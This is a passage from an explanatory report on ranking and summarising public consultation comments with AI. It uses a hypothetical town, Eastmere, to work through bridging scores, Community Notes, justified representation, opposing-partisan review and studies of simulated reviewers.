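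| Statement | True approval (drivers, walkers) | True score | Model's estimate (drivers, walkers) | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More parking | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| More buses | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4 |

Parking now beats buses, and the list presents the drivers' favourite as the best common ground.

Max-min agreement is especially sensitive to errors about small groups. Overestimating walkers' support for parking by 0.3 raises parking's bridging score by 0.3, but it would raise the estimate of overall support by only 0.06, because walkers are a fifth of the voters.

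Even an error that is the same for every statement can change the ranking. If the model underestimates walkers' approval by 0.2 each time, parking's score falls from 0.2 to 0. The drivers' approval determines closure's score, which stays at 0.1, so closure now ranks above parking. Simulated partisans are often more extreme than real ones, so errors like these are quite likely.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested ranking by guessed approval on social media. Around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The study compared five ranking methods with the platforms' own. For one, Diverse Approval, GPT-4o-mini guessed how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post needed at least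 3 for both, and the lower score determined its priority, so this method is max-min agreement with a model's guesses in place of votes.

The researchers say they had "not systematically validated" GPT-4o-mini's scores, which predicted what Republicans and Democrats would like. They didn't check these predictions against what real Republicans and Democrats liked. They did test the program that identified political and social posts, which was 89.3 per cent accurate.

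Across all five methods, hostility between the parties fell slightly. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Diverse Approval's own effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The experiment didn't measure whether the feeds favoured either party, so its results aren't evidence that guessed votes control slant.

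Two of the other methods scored posts for qualities such as compassion and curiosity. Stray and colleagues dropped a planned score for nuance because it mostly reflected comment length. A council using such a score would favour residents who write long letters.

Real votes have errors too, but those errors are easier to estimate. If 50 walkers vote and 60 per cent agree, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Eastmere should therefore ignore small differences in rank. If it uses a model's guesses, it should first compare them with real votes from each group on a sample of statements.

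### Divisive demands can be justified

Bridging can give a low rank to a demand that matters a lot to a minority. Suppose the 200 people in the smaller group live on Eastmere's side streets, and the third statement asks the council to keep lorries off those streets. Almost all of them (95 per cent) support it, but only 10 per cent of the other residents do. The rest don't want the lorries outside their own homes. The statement comes last, even if the lorries are the most dangerous problem in the consultation.

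*Community Notes* (2025) warns that bridging may neglect contentious claims that are verifiably true or false, and that it doesn't correct biases caused by omission.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that X had published 27.2 per cent of notes about scams but only 6.7 per cent of those about immigration and 6.3 per cent of those about Israel and Gaza. Notes on divisive subjects may be worse on average, so these figures don't prove that the method suppresses good ones.

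A displayed note can also disappear if later ratings are more divided. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that negative ratings from a small group with a different viewpoint contributed to this. According to the paper, these raters may be catching poor notes or rating for ideological reasons. In a consultation, a minority that blocks a statement could likewise be doing either.

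Ovadya and Thorburn would reply that bridging isn't meant to remove conflict from civic debate. That is a good defence if the council labels its list "points of agreement" and publishes the main disagreements next to it. Eastmere could also list the statements with the largest gap in support between groups. Closure would come first (0.85) and parking second (0.7). If the council published only the bridging list, officials would read about buses and might never learn that residents disagreed about the street.

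### Which division should the ranking bridge?

A statement supported by both sides of one division can still split people along another. Wojcik and colleagues placed viewpoints on a single line because adding a second line barely improved predictions on their small dataset. With 55.7 million ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second line improved predictions by about a quarter as much as the first had. They interpret the first line as left against right, and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

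Among notes in a larger dataset that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that were least divisive on the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of the most divisive. The single-line model treats the most divisive notes as ones that people found less helpful, and does not record that people at one end of the second line liked them.

Adding the second line to the formula wouldn't get these notes published, because their item terms would still be low. X would also have to change its rule. It could make the rule stricter by requiring agreement across both divisions, or more lenient by accepting agreement across either.

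A council that uses max-min agreement has to make this choice openly, by naming the groups. In Eastmere, 600 of the 1,000 residents want more buses. Suppose 100 residents can't walk from the bus stop to the shops, and only ten of them want more buses. If the council groups people by whether they can make that walk instead of by how they usually travel, the score for buses falls from 0.6 to 0.1, although no votes have changed. If 80 of the 100 want more parking, the score for parking rises from 0.2 to about 0.76, and parking ranks first.

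Adding a group can lower a statement's score but never raise it, so the council can't solve this by including every possible group. With enough groups, almost any statement will do badly in one of them, sometimes only because that group has few voters or the software mispredicted their votes. The peacebuilding project used the Community Notes formula alongside max-min agreement partly for this reason. Eastmere should probably choose a few groups before it sees the votes, explain why they matter to the decision, and publish the approval rate in each.

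### Does bridging reward vague statements?

If the peacebuilding project's organisers were right to worry about bland statements, "Put people first in the town centre" could top Eastmere's list.

In October 2026 Dong and colleagues tested this idea, which they had expected to be right. They call a statement ambiguous if people disagree about what it would allow in particular cases. For "Put people first", a case might be a disabled driver who wants to park outside the pharmacy. If a share *x* of readers think the statement allows this, the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). It is 0 if all readers agree, 0.36 if they split 90–10, and 1 if they split evenly. A statement's ambiguity is its average disagreement over many cases.

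They applied the measure to four sets of statements from Polis, one about regulating ride-hailing apps in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. A statement's bridging score was the lower of its approval rates in the two main opinion groups. Bridging scores had no significant association with ambiguity in any set, and varying the number of votes a statement needed for inclusion didn't produce a consistent positive association.

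Dong and colleagues also examined statements that an AI system had written to find common ground in small British discussion groups. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed only slightly, while disagreement changed little.

These results are good evidence against the idea that vague statements reliably rank highest, but they aren't conclusive. Language models wrote the cases and simulated the readers. In the one comparison with human readers, which used 20 university speech policies, the models' ranking correlated only moderately (0.48) with the human one. The researchers also didn't control for other features of the statements, such as length.

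A statement can also be clear but trivial. Nearly everyone in Eastmere might agree that the street needs another litter bin, and screening for ambiguity would not remove that statement from the list. Staff could also ask residents to rank the top statements by importance.

### Guaranteeing sizeable groups a place

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a condition called justified representation to stop a ranking from shutting out a large group. Suppose *n* people vote and the list has *k* places. If a group of at least *n*/*k* people all approve of the same statement, the list must include a statement that at least one of them approves of.

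For ten places and 1,000 voters, the threshold is 100 people. The list fails only if at least 100 people approve of the same missing statement but of nothing on the list. Suppose that 110 of the 270 residents who want the street closed for good approve of nothing on Eastmere's list. The list then fails, and adding the closure statement would fix it. Unlike max-min agreement, this condition doesn't require the council to name the groups in advance, because the votes determine them.

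The condition can lower the total bridging score. Revel and colleagues measure this loss as the best possible total without the condition divided by the best possible total with it. If Eastmere's ten statements each score 0.6 and the closure statement (0.1) replaces one of them, the total falls from 6.0 to 5.5, a ratio of about 1.09. In the worst case, the ratio with max-min agreement can equal the number of places, so a list of ten would lose 90 per cent of its score. If voters fall into a few groups, each with a statement that all its members approve of, the ratio is at most *k*/(*k* − *g*), where *k* is the number of places and *g* is the number of groups. For ten places and two groups, that is 1.25.

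Revel and colleagues tested the condition on comments about US campus protests, choosing eight comments for each of ten questions. They scored the comments in three ways: by total approvals, by max-min agreement among left, centre and right, and by a program that rated the text for qualities such as respect and reasoning. They used a fast approximate method to satisfy the condition.

| Scoring method | People with no comment they approve of (%) | The same, with the condition (%) | Price |
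|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 18 | 5 | 1.05 |
| Max-min agreement | 15 | 4 | 1.06 |
| Text rating | 4 | 2 | 1.18 |

With max-min agreement, the share of people left out fell by almost three quarters, while the total score fell by only about 6 per cent. The score fell so little partly because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy the condition.

The condition guarantees a minimum, not proportional representation. If only 90 of the people who want the street closed approved of nothing on the list, the council wouldn't have to add anything for them. A group of 300 might also get just one place.

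The guarantee depends on accurate votes as well. Participants in the campus discussions had each voted on only a few comments, so Revel and colleagues used software to predict the rest of their votes. They caution that these predictions may favour longer comments, which could help explain why the text rating left out so few people. In Eastmere, if software wrongly predicted that 20 of the 110 unrepresented residents wanted more buses, the group would shrink to 90 and lose its guaranteed place.

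## Can reviewers from opposing camps find and correct the slant that remains?

Before an official relies on a summary, Eastmere could ask residents on both sides of the argument about closing the shopping street to judge the same text, a method called opposing-partisan review. Their objections can improve the summary, but their approval doesn't show that it is accurate. Revising a summary until everyone likes it can also move it away from the balance of opinion in the comments.

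### How a review would work

For Eastmere's 1,000 comments, a review might have six steps:

1. Staff recruit residents who support the closure and residents who oppose it.
2. Each reviewer receives the summary, the number of people on each side, and a random batch of comments.
3. Staff don't tell reviewers whether a model, a council officer or a campaigner wrote the summary.
4. Reviewers rate the summary and list specific faults, with the numbers of the comments that show them.
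5. Staff check each objection against the comments and correct the summary where the objection holds.
6. Reviewers rate the old and new versions without knowing which is which.

Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, but apparently not the whole sequence on a real consultation.

Staff should recruit reviewers by their position on the closure, because party is a poor substitute. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* surveyed 7,434 Americans and found that views on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the main divide between liberals and conservatives.

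No volunteer will read 1,000 comments. *Habermolt* (2026), a proposal for AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, points out that AI can speed up a mediator's work without reducing how much the participants have to read and write. Eastmere could divide the comments among 40 reviewers from each camp, so that each reviewer reads 25 and every comment has a reader from both camps.

Reviewers need the batches of comments because without them they can rate a summary's tone but can't check whether it represents the comments fairly. For example, a reviewer would have to read the comment about the wheelchair and the pharmacy to see that "Some residents raised concerns about convenience" is unfair.

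Asking more questions about the summary doesn't solve this. Participants in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* rated each answer on approval, bias, fairness, how well it summarised the issue, and whether it included their own view. The ratings correlated so strongly that the researchers think they reflect one general attitude. So a reviewer who likes a summary will probably also call it complete.

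### Approval from both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* covers 20 US policy issues, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue, the researchers adapted ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, that ranged from neutral to highly charged. They collected eight answers to each question. Five models each gave their default answer, and the researchers had GPT write three more: one that took the liberal side, one that took the conservative side, and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph.

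Participants stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated every answer on seven statements, producing the 208,152 ratings in the PARETO dataset. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had asked people which party an answer favoured. Because an answer can favour neither party and still satisfy nobody, the PARETO researchers looked for answers that both sides approved of.

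They define a neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". Suppose four versions of Eastmere's summary receive these approval rates:

| Version | Opponents who approve (%) | Supporters who approve (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 68 | 66 | 2 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| D | 45 | 78 | 33 |

Version C has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer B, so C is excluded. The other three form the Pareto frontier, the set of versions for which no alternative raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. Maximum equal approval is the version on the frontier with the smallest gap, which is B. In symbols, it is the version *y* in the frontier *P* that minimises |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores.

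The table shows average approval over the 20 issues, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
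| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |

The balanced answer came closest to the ideal on 60 per cent of the issues, and the two sides' approval of it differed by less than 5 points on average. Every default except Grok's pleased liberals more. Grok's difference was just as small as the balanced answer's, partly because it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. It was also less popular with both sides, and it reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. (These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and several have successors.)

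Some groups were less happy with the balanced answers than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower. The researchers attribute these drops to people objecting to any mention of the other side. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

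PARETO tested answers to questions, so there were no underlying comments to misreport. In a consultation, equal approval could easily reward false balance. Eastmere's 300 supporters may prefer a summary that gives them 10 of its 20 sentences to an accurate one that gives them six, and the 700 opponents may not mind enough to offset that. The paper acknowledges that equal approval gives a smaller side more weight than its size would, and suggests that approval in proportion to each side's size might sometimes be a better target. A council could avoid the problem by first fixing each side's share of the summary, then using approval only to choose between wordings.

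### Judging a summary against one's own view

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* comes closer to a consultation because people judged summaries of other people's opinions. The researchers put each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs and tipping, to 300 Americans. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of the 3,000 replies. The 4,500 raters mentioned earlier wrote down their own view first, and also judged how informative a summary was and how useful it would be to policymakers.

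Writing down their own opinion first gives reviewers something definite to look for. But these reviewers had neither written nor seen the opinions being summarised. If nobody in the original group shared a reviewer's view, a faithful summary would leave it out and score badly. Each summary also had only six reviewers, and the researchers didn't choose them by side. Eastmere should recruit reviewers from the people who commented, and still give them the batches of comments to read.

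General-purpose models were poor substitutes for these raters, so the researchers trained a small model on the ratings. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's scores overall, at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

They used this trained judge to compare summaries by 18 models, whose overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 out of 1. Neutrality scores differed by only about 0.02, less than scores for any other quality. Eastmere would probably learn very little about which model to choose by asking whether the summaries sounded neutral.

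The earlier finding that models under-represent minority opinions also rests on this judge's scores. In summaries of 1,000 new opinions on tariffs, representation scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. In summaries of 1,000 opinions on how AI changes life, the difference was about 0.02. Both figures are uncertain because no person made the ratings and the judge was weakest at ranking models on representation.

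The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the idea that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. Summaries under-represented these opinions too, but most of the people who expressed them did not feel outnumbered. The overlap between the two groups was below 10 per cent. If Eastmere invites people who feel ignored to join the review, it may still miss the most unusual arguments.

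### What a round of objections changes

The best evidence on revising a text after criticism comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British participants in groups of about five. Each group discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

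1. Participants privately wrote their opinions.
2. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system treated these predictions as votes and returned the most successful drafts.
3. Participants ranked the drafts, then wrote private criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and participants ranked those.
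5. Participants chose between the first winner and the revised one.

In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. Tessler and colleagues tested whether this was only because the revision came later and people had worked for it. They had 245 new participants write criticisms, then rank statements from a version of the system that had seen the criticisms and a version that hadn't. People still preferred the statements that used their criticisms, even after the researchers allowed for length, so the criticisms themselves made the text more acceptable.

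Revising the group statement after criticism also changed whose views it reflected. Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis program to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, but 0.36 in the revised ones. This is probably because the first statement suited the majority, so most of the criticism came from the minority.

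That may be a good result for a group looking for common ground. In Eastmere, a similar shift would raise the weight given to the closure's supporters from 30 to about 37 per cent. People would like the text better, but an official who wanted to know how opinion divided would get a less accurate account. Staff should therefore let objections change the wording and the arguments, but change the proportions only if someone finds a counting error.

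Tessler and colleagues also found that the more popular statements were not clearly fairer when they compared the machine with human mediators. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but not significantly better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

The process also moved participants towards a shared position, widening the margin between the two sides within a group by about 8 percentage points on average. Reviewers who go through several rounds might likewise get used to the summary's point of view, so Eastmere should include some new reviewers in the final rating.

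Critics have questioned whether endorsement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation. It finds that a common theme in such criticism is that people must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. The Communications of the ACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. For a council, it is easier to act on the call for tracing and contesting, by linking each claim in the summary to comment numbers and publishing what staff did about each objection.

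In a later paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the machine's developers warn that seeking endorsement from large groups could produce short, bland statements. They also note that it is already hard to tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes invented ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and merging the results ten at a time, so that people could inspect the statements at every level.

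This would make errors easier to trace, but nobody has shown that it works at that scale, and uncommon arguments could get lost. The 90 Eastmere residents who worry about access to the pharmacy would average fewer than one per table. Nearly four in ten tables would have none of them, and at most of the others a single person would have to get the concern into the table's statement.

### Why both sides may object to a fair summary

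People with strong views tend to think even-handed coverage is biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of US television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps and Israel's responsibility for it.

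| What viewers reported | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment (1 = biased against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = biased towards it) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References favourable to Israel (%) | 16 | 19 | 42 |
| References unfavourable to Israel (%) | 57 | 54 | 26 |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel (%) | 68 | 65 | 37 |

Vallone and colleagues think partisans saw bias for two reasons. People who believe the evidence favours their side will see an even account as unfair, even if they agree with their opponents about what it contains. The two groups also disagreed about what the account contained, and gave different estimates of favourable and unfavourable references. Partisans who knew more about the events saw more bias, so a panel of Eastmere's best-informed campaigners might be especially hard to satisfy.

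Complaints from both sides don't prove that an account is fair, either, because one side may be exaggerating a real bias. The neutral viewers also thought the programmes leaned slightly against Israel, and their estimates of the references were very close to the pro-Israeli group's.

The effect doesn't always occur. In pilot studies after the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues found that Carter and Reagan supporters did not generally see articles as hostile, and few of these supporters still cared much about the election. Similarly low interest might help explain why both sides in PARETO accepted the balanced answers, since its participants came from an online survey panel and not from campaigns.

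Eastmere can reduce the problem by giving more weight to objections that staff can check, such as "Lost trade gets one sentence, although 310 people raised it". An objection like "This is biased against drivers" is harder to check and may reflect the reviewer's feelings. A few reviewers with no strong opinion would also help, as the neutral students did, by showing whether people outside one camp share its complaints.

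### Too few reviewers, or too few camps

A difference in approval can also be chance. If *n* people on each side review a summary and their approval rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the gap is:

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

With 100 reviewers on each side and approval near 50 per cent, the gap between the two sides' approval rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The gap would have to be about 14 points before Eastmere could be reasonably confident that it wasn't chance. Lowering that threshold to 5 points would take about 770 reviewers on each side, but only 300 people wrote in favour of the closure.

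Even PARETO averaged only about 93 people per side for each type of answer on each issue. Its five-point ratings are less noisy than yes-or-no ratings, but its results for single issues are much less certain than its averages over all 20.

Finding faults takes far fewer people. If each reviewer independently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a particular omission, at least one of 20 reviewers will notice it 88 per cent of the time. A small panel's objections are therefore useful, but Eastmere shouldn't rely much on its approval ratings.

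Both camps may also approve of a summary that leaves out a third group. Suppose 60 residents want the street closed only at weekends, but the council's form made them tick "support" or "oppose". Half ticked each box, and the summary doesn't mention weekends. A random panel of 100 opponents would include about four of these residents, and a panel of 100 supporters about ten. Even if all of them disapproved of the summary, large majorities on both panels could still approve of it.

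*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* recognises that an issue may have more than two sides and suggests choosing them by a rule much like justified representation. To guarantee a place for 60 people out of 1,000, Eastmere would need 17 sides, which is too many for a review panel. The shared-out reading is more practical. It starts from the comments, as an audit of coverage does, so two reviewers would read each request for a weekend closure and could check whether the summary includes it.

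### Can simulated reviewers replace people?

A model could write objections in minutes. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to stand in for people who criticise draft statements, in a procedure like the Habermas Machine's. They argue that a stand-in is good enough if the procedure ends with a result worth as much to the participants as the one they would have reached themselves, even if the stand-in doesn't use the person's words. They conclude that training such stand-ins is feasible.

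The most detailed recent test is in a doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated 138 Swiss lawmakers using their votes, speeches and other records from between 2003 and 2023. For each of 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote, a model drafted a statement for each party. The party's simulated lawmakers reported what the draft got right, left out and distorted, and the model revised it over five rounds.

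Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records. A statement covered a faction if the faction's simulated members rated it at least 3.75 out of 5 on average. The table's second column shows how often the final statement covered clearly more factions than the party's own press release. For the third column, a model rated the texts using the lawmakers' actual speeches on the proposals. The last column shows how well the two kinds of rating agreed about the press releases, where 1 is perfect agreement.

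| Party | Better than press release, simulated lawmakers | Better than press release, ratings from speeches | Agreement between ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats (left) | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens (left) | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP (centre-right) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party (right) | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |

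The simulated lawmakers were much more consistent with the speeches for the left-wing parties than for the Swiss People's Party. For the FDP, most of the apparent improvements disappeared when the ratings came from speeches. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative positions may be more varied, or that right-wing speakers may be less direct about what they want done, but can't rule out bias in the model's training data.

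No real lawmaker rated the statements, so even the comparison with speeches only checks one model-based rating against another. The simulated lawmakers also reviewed texts for their own party rather than about a dispute with their rivals. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that a statement can cover every faction while hiding the disagreements between them.

An earlier chapter of the thesis found a similar imbalance among ordinary voters. After training on Brazilians' choices between policies, models predicted the remaining choices more accurately for people who were liberal, younger or better educated. Those models are now old, but the pattern is a serious problem for opposing-partisan review. If simulated left-wing reviewers raise the objections that real ones would, but simulated right-wing reviewers don't, the revisions will mostly fix the left's complaints and so add slant.

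Simulated approval is no safer. Feroz and Kunst's simulated conservatives liked the reworded headlines that made no difference to real ones.

Eastmere could test simulated reviewers by giving them a summary that a real panel has already reviewed. For example, staff might have confirmed ten faults raised by supporters of the closure and ten raised by opponents. If the simulated panel found eight of the faults raised by supporters but only three of those raised by opponents, the council shouldn't use it alone. The council could still add the simulated objections to the list that staff check against the comments, because each check takes only a few minutes and may catch a fault that everybody else missed.
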